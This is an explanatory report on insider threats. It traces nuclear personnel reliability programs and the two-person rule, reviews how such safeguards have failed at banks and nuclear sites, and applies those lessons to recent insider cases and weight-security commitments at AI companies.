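# Insider threats: from nuclear weapons surety to the security of AI companies

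## How do nuclear weapons programs guard against their own staff?

An insider threat is the risk that a person with authorized access to something valuable uses that access to cause harm, whether intentionally, under coercion or by mistake. Banks and bullion carriers faced this problem long before nuclear weapons existed, and *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, collects some of their cases. In 1983, a malicious employee at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport gave robbers a front-door key, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. In 2004, two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast opened the vault to thieves under coercion, because a gang was holding their relatives. (A court later acquitted one of them of conspiring with the gang.) Insiders can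 also help thieves through carelessness. In 1855, thieves stole gold on its way from London to Paris after one of them took a wax impression of a safe key that a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

AI companies also have an insider problem, and much of it concerns model weights, the numbers learned in training that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. With a weights file, as with a warhead, one person can do harm that nobody can undo, though the two otherwise have almost nothing in common. A company cannot in practice reverse a leak, because it has no way to recall a file that somebody else holds and can copy again.

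Nuclear programs call their goal surety, meaning the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control, although the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition, according to a footnote in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter. People in the field speak informally of the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the President authorizes its use and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) spells this out in four standards: weapons in accidents must produce no nuclear yield, nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without orders, nobody may do so inadvertently, and weapons must have adequate physical security. A disloyal or unstable staff member mostly threatens the second and fourth standards, on deliberate acts and physical security.

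Weapon designers must keep the chance of a premature detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a credible accident. The rules on staff rely on procedures and people's judgment, with no comparable numerical limit.

### Where the reliability program came from

In the 1950s, one person could sometimes reach a nuclear weapon with little to stop him. A former analyst at the US research organization RAND, quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, recalled that US nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one man alone could have set off an unauthorized detonation. RAND, then an Air Force think tank, studied the danger, and its report, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), became a key document in the history of nuclear safety. The report proposed locks on the weapons themselves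 and wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming until they detect, for example, the acceleration of a real flight. Either measure would stop a lone person at the weapon, whatever his state of mind.

The mental state of staff was also a concern. In 1958, an American sergeant with a pistol threatened suicide in a nuclear weapons storage building at RAF Sculthorpe, a base in eastern England. The US Air Force began screening people for nuclear duty in 1962, and by 1965 a personnel reliability program (PRP) covered all the armed services.

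In June 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote the attached paper, which listed four purposes for the locks. As Pedersen recounts, the first was to protect the weapons from "an individual psychotic", and the last was to prevent theft by an organized group or a foreign power.

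### From selection to removal

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual the department last amended in 2022. It implements the policy in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016).

The program applies to specific posts, and commanders must keep the number of these posts to the minimum that the mission needs. A post is "critical" if its holder has both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or controls the codes and authenticators that release weapons. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to do something to a weapon that could arm, detonate, disable or degrade it and could go unnoticed in normal operations. A post is "controlled" if its holder has access without that knowledge, controls who gets in, or serves as an armed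 guard. Pilots and missile crews therefore hold critical posts, while crane operators and many guards hold controlled ones. The program doesn't cover clerks and cooks at the same unit.

A certifying official decides who may fill these posts. This official is a military or civilian superior who has enough personal contact with the staff to keep judging them afterward. A reviewing official one level up vouches for the certifying official. Pedersen notes that one can keep asking who guards the guardians forever. The Department of Defense stops at the reviewing official, who need not be in the program if they have no other nuclear duties.

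Before certifying anyone, the official works through several kinds of evidence:

- a security investigation, which must support Top Secret eligibility for a critical post and Secret for a controlled one, and which investigators repeat every five years;
- health records, including mental health and dental records, which trained medical staff screen for anything that bears on reliability;
- the personnel file and whatever else people at the base know about the candidate's conduct;
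- a personal interview, which the official must conduct in person and may not fold into a routine briefing for newcomers.

Candidates must also undergo drug testing and show that they can master the technical work. The Department of Defense sets four criteria. Candidates must be dependable, alert and technically proficient; be flexible, including in emergencies; have good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States; and have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

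Officials mostly use their own judgment to decide who is fit for the reliability program. They get guidance on nine areas of concern, from personal conduct and mental health to finances, crime, alcohol, drugs and misuse of computer systems, each with a list of facts that count against a person and facts that mitigate. Debt and unexplained affluence are both warning signs. A few conditions disqualify someone automatically, among them drug trafficking, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and the loss of a security clearance. The official's own loss of confidence in someone is also on the automatic list, so even that list leaves room for judgment. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, pointed out in 2025 that the nine areas leave out foreign influence and foreign preference, which the ordinary clearance guidelines include. Presumably the clearance investigation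 has already dealt with them, since the reliability program is a second filter that relies on it.

For as long as a certified person holds the post, the certifying official must watch their performance and behavior "on a frequent and consistent basis", both on and off duty. Staff must also agree to let officials see their police records, credit reports and medical files. If someone works out of sight or has been away, the official must compensate with extra interviews, drug tests, credit checks or calls to a previous supervisor. Some staff who handle nuclear command and control also face random polygraph examinations.

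Because supervisors can't see everything, everyone in the program must also report any behavior or circumstance, their own or a colleague's, that might affect reliability. A pilot who reports a new prescription or a failing marriage may lose the work he trained for. The Department of Defense makes reporting somewhat less risky by allowing suspension, which takes a person off nuclear duties without starting the process of expulsion. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it to a year in three-month steps. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until the results of a mental health assessment are in.

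Decertification is the more serious measure. The certifying official must give the person written reasons within 15 working days of concluding that they no longer meet the standards, and the reviewing official must then approve or reject the decision. An approved decertification goes on the person's permanent record. People can return if the cause has gone, but only with the approval of the head of their military department or agency. After alcohol use disorder, they also need treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favorable psychological evaluation. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and the Navy accept written rebuttals to a decision and the Navy lets its own personnel appeal, while the Air Force allows only a request that a higher authority reconsider.

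The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the warheads, runs a parallel Human Reliability Program under federal regulation 10 CFR 712. According to the Department of Defense, this program has the same main elements: a clearance, a medical evaluation, a file check, proof of qualifications, an interview and periodic re-evaluation. Only people covered by one of the two programs may be near a nuclear weapon without an escort.

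Russia and the United States have screened their nuclear personnel differently. Moon's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* describes what American officials learned while helping the Russian directorate in charge of nuclear warheads with its screening, from the 1990s until 2013. The Americans tested their whole workforce at random, to deter misconduct and remove people with drinking or drug problems. The Russians focused on whether someone was fit to escort a warhead that day. They asked whether the Americans had a test for a hangover (they did not), and during field exercises they set up a tent where stressed personnel could sleep or listen to calming music before retaking a reaction test. Someone who failed usually missed the operation and faced nothing worse unless the problem grew. Moon, who managed the American side, thought that combining the approaches would have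 made both programs more effective, but neither government wanted to. The Russian approach has a clear advantage where self-reporting matters, because the consequences of admitting to a bad night are so minor.

### The two-person rule

Because screening can fail, the second safeguard is a two-person rule. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present. Both must be certified under a reliability program, be familiar with the task, and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. The Department of Defense ranks this rule as the most important part of procedural security.

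Pedersen traced the two-person rule, often thought to be a Cold War invention, back to earlier methods of protecting money. In 1855, bullion safes carried by train had two locks with different keys, and the railway company kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open a safe on the way. In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that companies renting out safe deposit boxes never keep a key to a rented box, never leave an open vault unattended, and open and close the vault with two people present. The committee cared mainly about liability. If a customer claimed that jewels had vanished, a company whose attendants handled both keys out of the customer's sight would struggle to show that it had not been negligent. By 1914, one such company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, one held by the renter and one by the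 company.

Anyone designing such a control, in Pedersen's analysis, has three questions to answer:

1. What is the threat to the asset? A petty thief and a nation-state want different things and bring very different resources.
2. How should the control fit that threat?
3. How does the organization know that the two people are protecting their own access from misuse?

Nuclear weapons programs use two kinds of control to guard against their own staff, engineered and procedural. An engineered control makes it physically or technically hard for one person to act. For example, the Titan II missile would launch only if two keys turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Early coded locks on warheads split the code between two men, each of whom set half. A procedural control depends on people following a rule. When the Brookings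 Institution published a study of nuclear operations in 1987, the Navy's submarine weapons still had no coded locks. The Navy relied instead on the number of people involved in a launch. Two teams of officers checked the order, and crew members outside the launch sequence handed over the keys.

Software allows engineered controls stricter than a second signature. Pedersen describes a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which one administrator's change to a computer takes effect only if a second administrator independently makes the same change. When the researchers asked test users to plant back doors, each user did it differently, so the system caught every back door. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would still get it through.

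Cryptography can also divide the secret itself. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing. When *k* = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but a lone holder learns nothing because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Larger values of *k* use curves of higher degree. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, protects a recovery key for the internet's address system this way, and at least five holders must combine their shares to rebuild it.

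Nuclear programs use a procedural safeguard called "no-lone zones", areas that nobody may enter alone. The Air Force requires each person working in these zones to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), know the surety rules for the task, be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act quickly, have completed nuclear surety training, and have orders to do that particular job. Under the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive "or other crucial asset".

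Of the five Air Force conditions, the ability to detect a wrong act does the most to make the second person useful. Pedersen did not find it in a 1979 Navy document, which simply listed a two-man rule among other measures. By definition, someone in a critical post has the technical knowledge to do things to a weapon that may go unnoticed in normal operations. An untrained guard standing a yard away could watch a technician do something wrong and think he was doing his job. Only another person who knows the task can tell the difference. An older Department of Energy order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, also requires both people to be placed where they can see what is going on.

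In the Russian variant that Moon describes, a third person supervises while two people carry out any operation on a warhead. At the points where trains deliver warheads, the Russians also insisted on bulletproof glass inside the operations center to separate the train's security crew from the site's own guards. Both groups had the same clearances and access to the weapons, and the glass was there to stop them from colluding.

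### How the two safeguards fit together

Nuclear weapons programs screen staff for reliability to lower the chance that any one of them is dangerous, and they use a two-person rule to limit what a dangerous person can do alone. Suppose screening lets through one dangerous person in a thousand. Without the two-person rule, each of those people could cause the worst possible harm on any working day. If staff are paired at random, the chance that both members of a pair are dangerous is about one in a million.

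The Department of Defense's rules link screening to the two-person rule. Staff can get an interim certification while a new background investigation is still running, but two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team, because neither investigation would be finished. The rules also allow close supervision to replace screening. They define "access" as the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, and a visitor does not count as having access while watched by certified people who could spot an unauthorized act. A site can therefore admit an uncertified repairman without months of investigation.

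The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two people's failings are independent. Friendship, a shared grievance, or a recruiter who approaches both people would break that independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends rotating the members of two-person teams to guard against complacency, but rotation should also make it harder for a pair to plan anything together.

Coercion is harder to deal with. Screening looks for vulnerabilities to blackmail, such as debts and secrets, but a gang that takes hostages doesn't need them. Both keyholders at the Northern Bank could have passed every test of character and still opened the vault. The early rules that Pedersen studied asked for honesty, prudence and integrity in keyholders, but he found nothing in them about what keyholders should do if someone threatens their families.

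## How well have these safeguards worked?

Nobody outside the nuclear weapons programs can say how much harm these safeguards have prevented, and probably nobody inside can either. The public record includes only insiders who were caught, and governments classify much of the information about them. There is also no comparison group, because no government has withheld screening from part of its arsenal to measure the effect.

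One Russian theft gives some idea of how much could be missing. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, while his colleagues were out of the room. The plant did not know anything was missing, according to Camp and Williams in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories. The authorities caught Smirnov only through a chance encounter involving stolen batteries.

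None of the published cases below involves an insider stealing a nuclear weapon or setting one off. That is some evidence that the safeguards work, but a mediocre system could have the same record if attempts are very rare.

### Who the reliability program removes

GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reported that about 66,500 people were in the personnel reliability program in 1990. For several years, officials had permanently decertified less than 4% of the people in the program annually, or at most about 2,700 people a year at its 1990 size. The reasons included substance abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions and poor physical or mental health. This rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean that supervisors were vigilant or that the initial screening let in too many unsuitable people.

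The auditors, who visited only four sites, found some evidence of lax screening. At one site they read 54 personnel files and found six people who had used drugs before joining the service. One had twice told interviewers about using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The Department of Defense was then drafting rules that would set the limit at six times. Teenage marijuana use is weak evidence that someone is dangerous, but the files did not explain why officials had overlooked the drug use, so nobody could check their judgment.

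When few staff are dangerous, even careful screening can flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. A hypothetical organization has 10,000 staff, 5 of them dangerous, and gives everyone a check that catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The check would flag 4 of the dangerous people and miss the fifth. It would also flag about 500 harmless people, so only about 1 in 126 flags would be correct.

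The check is still much better than guessing, since someone it flags is about 16 times as likely to be dangerous as the average employee. But for even half of the flags to be right, it could flag only 4 harmless people, an error rate of 0.04%. Interviews and medical files are very unlikely to be that accurate. This is an argument for responses that do little harm to an innocent person, such as the program's temporary suspensions.

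### Warnings that nobody passed on

The reliability program depends on colleagues to speak up, and in the early 1990s they seldom did. A senior Pentagon official for nuclear matters told GAO that reports from peers were rarely a factor in alerting supervisors.

Two Navy cases from 1989 ended in deaths. In one, a member of the program talked about suicide and reincarnation, but fellow servicemen thought this was a joke and did not tell a superior. The person later died by suicide while on guard duty. In the other, colleagues knew that someone carried an unauthorized handgun, drank too much and talked about having no problem killing anyone. That person killed three people and then died by suicide. The directive in force did not require anyone to report a colleague, but the new draft did, and it warned that failing to report could count against a person's own reliability.

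Making reports compulsory doesn't remove people's reasons for keeping quiet. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) gives examples of those reasons from well outside the nuclear field. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, drew partly on a 2011 workshop that compared insider problems across industries. Their cases come from intelligence agencies, armed forces, bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers, as well as nuclear sites. They chose cases that illustrate mistakes, so the guide is good evidence of how safeguards fail, but it can't show how often they do. Sagan told the Stanford News Service (2017) that insider threats are "ubiquitous" in national security organizations, although he and Bunn wrote in the guide that serious ones may well be rare in nuclear security.

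The guide has ten lessons, and four of them bear directly on screening and the two-person rule. Managers should not assume that:

- serious insider problems happen only in other organizations;
- background checks will solve the problem;
- people will read red flags properly;
- insiders will never conspire.

The guide's main example of misread red flags is the shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people there and wounded 29. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden to peers and supervisors. An FBI-led task force in San Diego also had emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist, reportedly the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

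Bunn and Sagan, who rely here on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, attribute the failure mostly to incentives and paperwork. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Each post kept its detailed files on Hasan's conduct, and the Army destroyed them when he moved on. The evaluations that went with him were all positive. He was about to leave Walter Reed, the Army hospital where he worked, so his superiors there only had to wait until he was another post's responsibility. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. The San Diego task force and its counterpart in Washington each believed that the other was watching his emails.

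The nuclear reliability program deals with part of this. A decertification goes on the permanent record, and the official who certifies people must know them personally. But the program can't make colleagues want to report each other. Between 2002 and 2008, a laborer named Sharif Mobley had unescorted access at five US nuclear power plants, though not to their vital areas. The plants were civilian sites outside the military program. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. In 2010, police in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

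Warning signs look obvious in cases like these, but they may be of limited use for identifying saboteurs in advance. In one study that the guide cites, the saboteur's behavior had already worried supervisors or coworkers in 97% of the cases of computer sabotage by insiders. That figure leaves out the employees who worried their coworkers and never sabotaged anything. They could outnumber the saboteurs a hundred to one, as in the invented example.

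### Insiders who would pass a loyalty test

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and reached seven buildings on Capitol Hill. The letters read "Death to America" and praised Allah, but Bunn and Sagan judge, on the best available evidence, that they came from Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's laboratory for infectious diseases, who never stood trial.

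Ivins had no sympathy for al-Qaeda. His main motive, on this account, was to renew national interest in the threat of anthrax. He had helped develop a controversial anthrax vaccine, and an attack would make his work more relevant, increase his patent fees and perhaps impress a woman he worked with. Bunn and Sagan argue that he did not intend to kill many people, since a scientist with his skills could have killed far more. They class him as an insider with horrific judgment but no malicious purpose, though they admit he is close to the line. That seems generous, given that he mailed anthrax. Their practical point holds either way, because an investigator looking for disloyalty or ties to terrorists would have found neither.

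Other insiders passed their checks because they had not yet done anything wrong, or because they knew how the checks worked. Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years before he began stealing uranium. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who also spied for Moscow, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph test.

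Camp and Williams tested whether spies like these have much in common with nuclear insiders. They identified patterns in ten espionage cases from between 1941 and 2001, then looked for them in seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. Money was a motive in seven of the ten spy cases and in five of the seven nuclear ones. In both groups, several people acted after a setback such as a divorce, a denied promotion or a pay cut. The nuclear thieves often wanted so little that supervisors looking for unexplained wealth would not notice it. Smirnov hoped to buy a stove and a refrigerator, and an American temporary worker who took uranium oxide wanted to take his girlfriend out to dinner.

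Most people in both groups also used the access that their jobs gave them. Software that looks for unusual behavior will therefore miss many of them, because they appeared to be doing their normal work. None of the seven nuclear sites had a strong culture of reporting. With so few cases, this evidence is suggestive at best. The spy cases were also selected deliberately, and there was no comparison group of harmless employees, many of whom also get divorced.

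Most of the seven nuclear cases happened outside the United States, and several sites had skipped basic precautions. Rodney Wilkinson, who planted explosives at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant in 1982, never went through a background investigation. The one clear success was at Los Alamos, where a radiation detector at the exit caught a technician leaving with a piece of contaminated gold.

US nuclear sites have had trouble putting their own rules into practice too. In 2014 the Department of Energy set up an Insider Threat Program to coordinate its existing security, counterintelligence and personnel measures. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that, more than eight years later, the department still fell short on 7 of the 26 minimum standards for federal insider threat programs. Outside reviewers had given it about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, but it had no formal system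 for tracking its responses. NASA, which the department was paying for technical help, ended its review early because so little had changed.

One of the unmet standards was monitoring what users do on all classified networks. Officials told the auditors that they had not counted the department's stand-alone classified networks, so they did not know how much they were failing to monitor. For 2017, the last year with data, the department reported about 250 unclassified insider incidents and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. A few were malicious, including one in which a person accepted nearly $500,000 in bribes.

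By spring 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations as implemented and rated the other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and on assessing resources, as partially addressed. It based four of the five closures mainly on an order that the department rewrote in December 2024. The new order is an improvement, but it is not yet evidence that the department catches more insiders. The audit examined the coordinating program and did not test how well the department's reliability screening or two-person rule worked.

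### When both people fail

The case for the two-person rule rests on how unlikely it is that two people paired at random are both dangerous. In an invented example where 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is one in a million. This argument is fragile because the risk grows with the number of pairs. If a hypothetical organization with the same rate divided 10,000 staff into 5,000 random pairs, the chance that at least one pair consisted of two dangerous people would be about 1 in 200, assuming nobody influences anybody else.

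Now suppose that a dangerous person can win over their partner one time in ten, through friendship, money or a shared grievance. About 2 pairs in 1,000 contain a dangerous person, so both members will be compromised in about 1 pair in 5,000, and this organization should expect to have one such pair. The rule is 200 times weaker if dangerous people are even this modestly persuasive.

The 1 in 1,000 figure doesn't matter when robbers use coercion, because they don't need anyone dangerous on the staff. In the Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983, as Pedersen recounts, six armed men poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who held the vault's keys and combinations, and the guards gave in. Splitting the combination protected the gold only while the robbers didn't know whom to threaten, and a colleague of the guards had told them. In the Northern Bank robbery of 2004, two-person control meant that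 the gang had to threaten two households instead of one. They took over two officials' homes on a Sunday night, getting into one of them by posing as police. The next day both men worked until the bank closed, then let the thieves in after their colleagues left at six. The gang removed £26.5 million over two hours.

People who run nuclear security tend to discount conspiracies. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most called a single insider a highly credible threat and nobody said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the cases in one database of crimes at guarded sites. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service revealed the attempt and took credit for foiling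 it, and an official at the atomic energy ministry later told Bunn what the material was.

The two-person rule is still useful. Camp and Williams list failure to use it among the lapses in two of their seven nuclear cases, including Smirnov's. He waited for his colleagues to leave the room, so requiring one of them to stay would have made his thefts much harder.

### Do more guards help?

Adding a third person to a two-person team, or posting more guards, does not necessarily improve security. Bunn and Sagan's guide gives an example from India. In 1984 the government posted extra security at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's residence after death threats that followed an assault on Sikh separatists. The officer in charge was thinking about outside attackers. Two of her own guards, one of them a longtime favorite, killed her that October.

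After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire in three ways. Each added guard raises the chance that at least one is working for the enemy. If 1 guard in 1,000 is, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing a traitor, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Guards may also make less effort when they expect others to do the job, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

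The psychologist Don Norman suspected that the second problem, which Sagan called social shirking, lay behind the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but nobody noticed switches that were apparently upside down. Norman (2004), *With safety and security, more can be less*, added a fourth problem: dedicated workers get around any security measure that stops them from working. Bunn saw something similar at a Russian institute, where staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because fumes from the building next door kept setting it off. Any insider planning a theft would have known that detection was weaker that day.

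Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but doubted they are strong enough to make extra guards useless. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Against three attackers, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. Guards at some US power plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight.

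This reply is stronger for armed attacks than for theft, because twenty loyal guards can outshoot one traitor but can't stop a theft they don't notice.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how quickly shirking grows. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. If *n* guards each succeed with probability *e*, and one success is enough, the force as a whole succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The two assumptions then give very different results:

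| Guards | Force's chance of success, subtracting 15 points | Force's chance of success, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn's version is more plausible, since it is hard to imagine six guards being worth nothing, but neither version is based on data. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security force and found support for two of Sagan's three problems. Infiltration could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire. The model is built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not how large the effects are at a real site. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further than Bunn and considered redundancy of little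 relevance to nuclear security.

Bunn proposed settling the question with results from mock attacks, in which US nuclear sites test their guards using equipment similar to laser tag. But in January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that the contractor guarding Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had cheated on these tests for years. Managers told the plant's security officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and some participants said that defenders had disabled their sensors so that hits would not register. The guards had earned ratings of "outstanding", and the company had received $2.2 million in bonuses.

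## What have insiders done at AI companies, and how do the companies respond?

In three recent cases, employees of AI companies took, or allegedly sought, conversations, documents and code. One case has led to a conviction, and the other two are still allegations. None of the three involves stolen model weights, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a theft reaches court only if someone notices it.

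### A recorder behind a television

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that sweeps the company's offices for bugs found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments.

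On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and is accused of planting a secret recording device. Prosecutors say security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also used its own AI models to analyze the device and work out who had planted it. The FBI alleges that in late September he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about making and encrypting audio recordings, and that he asked a workplace tool where executives held meetings.

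OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. On November 6 he pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He remained in custody, with his next hearing set for November 17, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and a Saudi military official later rebooked them. The defense says the official is an in-law and his wife left because of a visa problem. As of mid-October, prosecutors had alleged no motive and had not accused any foreign government of directing him, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026).

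The sweep found the device quickly, and OpenAI then suspended Alfozan's network access, put him on leave and closed parts of the office to him. Yet on October 5, before his arrest, he allegedly got into the room again and looked behind the television. The company was timing his dismissal to suit the FBI's investigation, which may explain why he was still an employee but not why he could still enter the room. A nuclear-style no-lone zone would have made the device much harder to plant. It would require locking the room whenever fewer than two people are in it, which seems a small burden for the few rooms where executives discuss secrets.

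### Documents at Google, code at xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

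In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven trade-secret convictions stand, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

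For nearly a year, Google's control over outgoing data failed to stop an employee from copying secrets to a personal account on the company's own cloud service. The theft doesn't seem to have been very skillful. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in its account of the ruling.

The third case concerns Xuechen Li, one of the first 20 or so engineers at Elon Musk's xAI, who had broad access to its technology through his work. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on July 25, 2025, he copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage and tried to cover his tracks. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that he admitted the theft in writing and in meetings, with his lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe*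 (2025) reports that he is accused of taking the company's "entire code base".

Li denies wrongdoing. In September 2025 a judge ordered him to hand over his devices temporarily and barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its data. The emergency order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), did not settle whether he stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, and the same judge dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything. OpenAI says that Li never worked there. xAI's case against Li was still open when she dismissed the OpenAI suit.

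In its complaint, xAI lists safeguards it had in place, including background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and a certificate that departing staff sign confirming they have returned everything. Li signed the certificate a week after the alleged copying. The signed certificate is useful in court but can't recover a copied file. Screening for money trouble would not have helped either, because xAI says Li had just sold about $7 million of its shares.

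### What the companies promise

AI companies have started to adopt technical versions of the two-person rule. When Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, it said that access to model weights needed approval from two people and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security controls in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring multi-party approval for sensitive actions, and running models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections.

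Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect smaller files. If a company caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte weights file would take more than 11 days to leave, long enough that someone should notice, but a ten-megabyte folder of documents would take only ten seconds. Such a cap would have done little to protect the documents Ding took, and it would do nothing to stop someone from carrying their own recorder out in a bag.

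The companies promise less about insiders than their lists of controls suggest. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counts people as sophisticated insiders if they have or can request access to systems that process weights. So the standard promised protection only from staff who neither had such access nor could request it. Two-person approval restrains the people with access, so Anthropic's practice may well be better than its promise.

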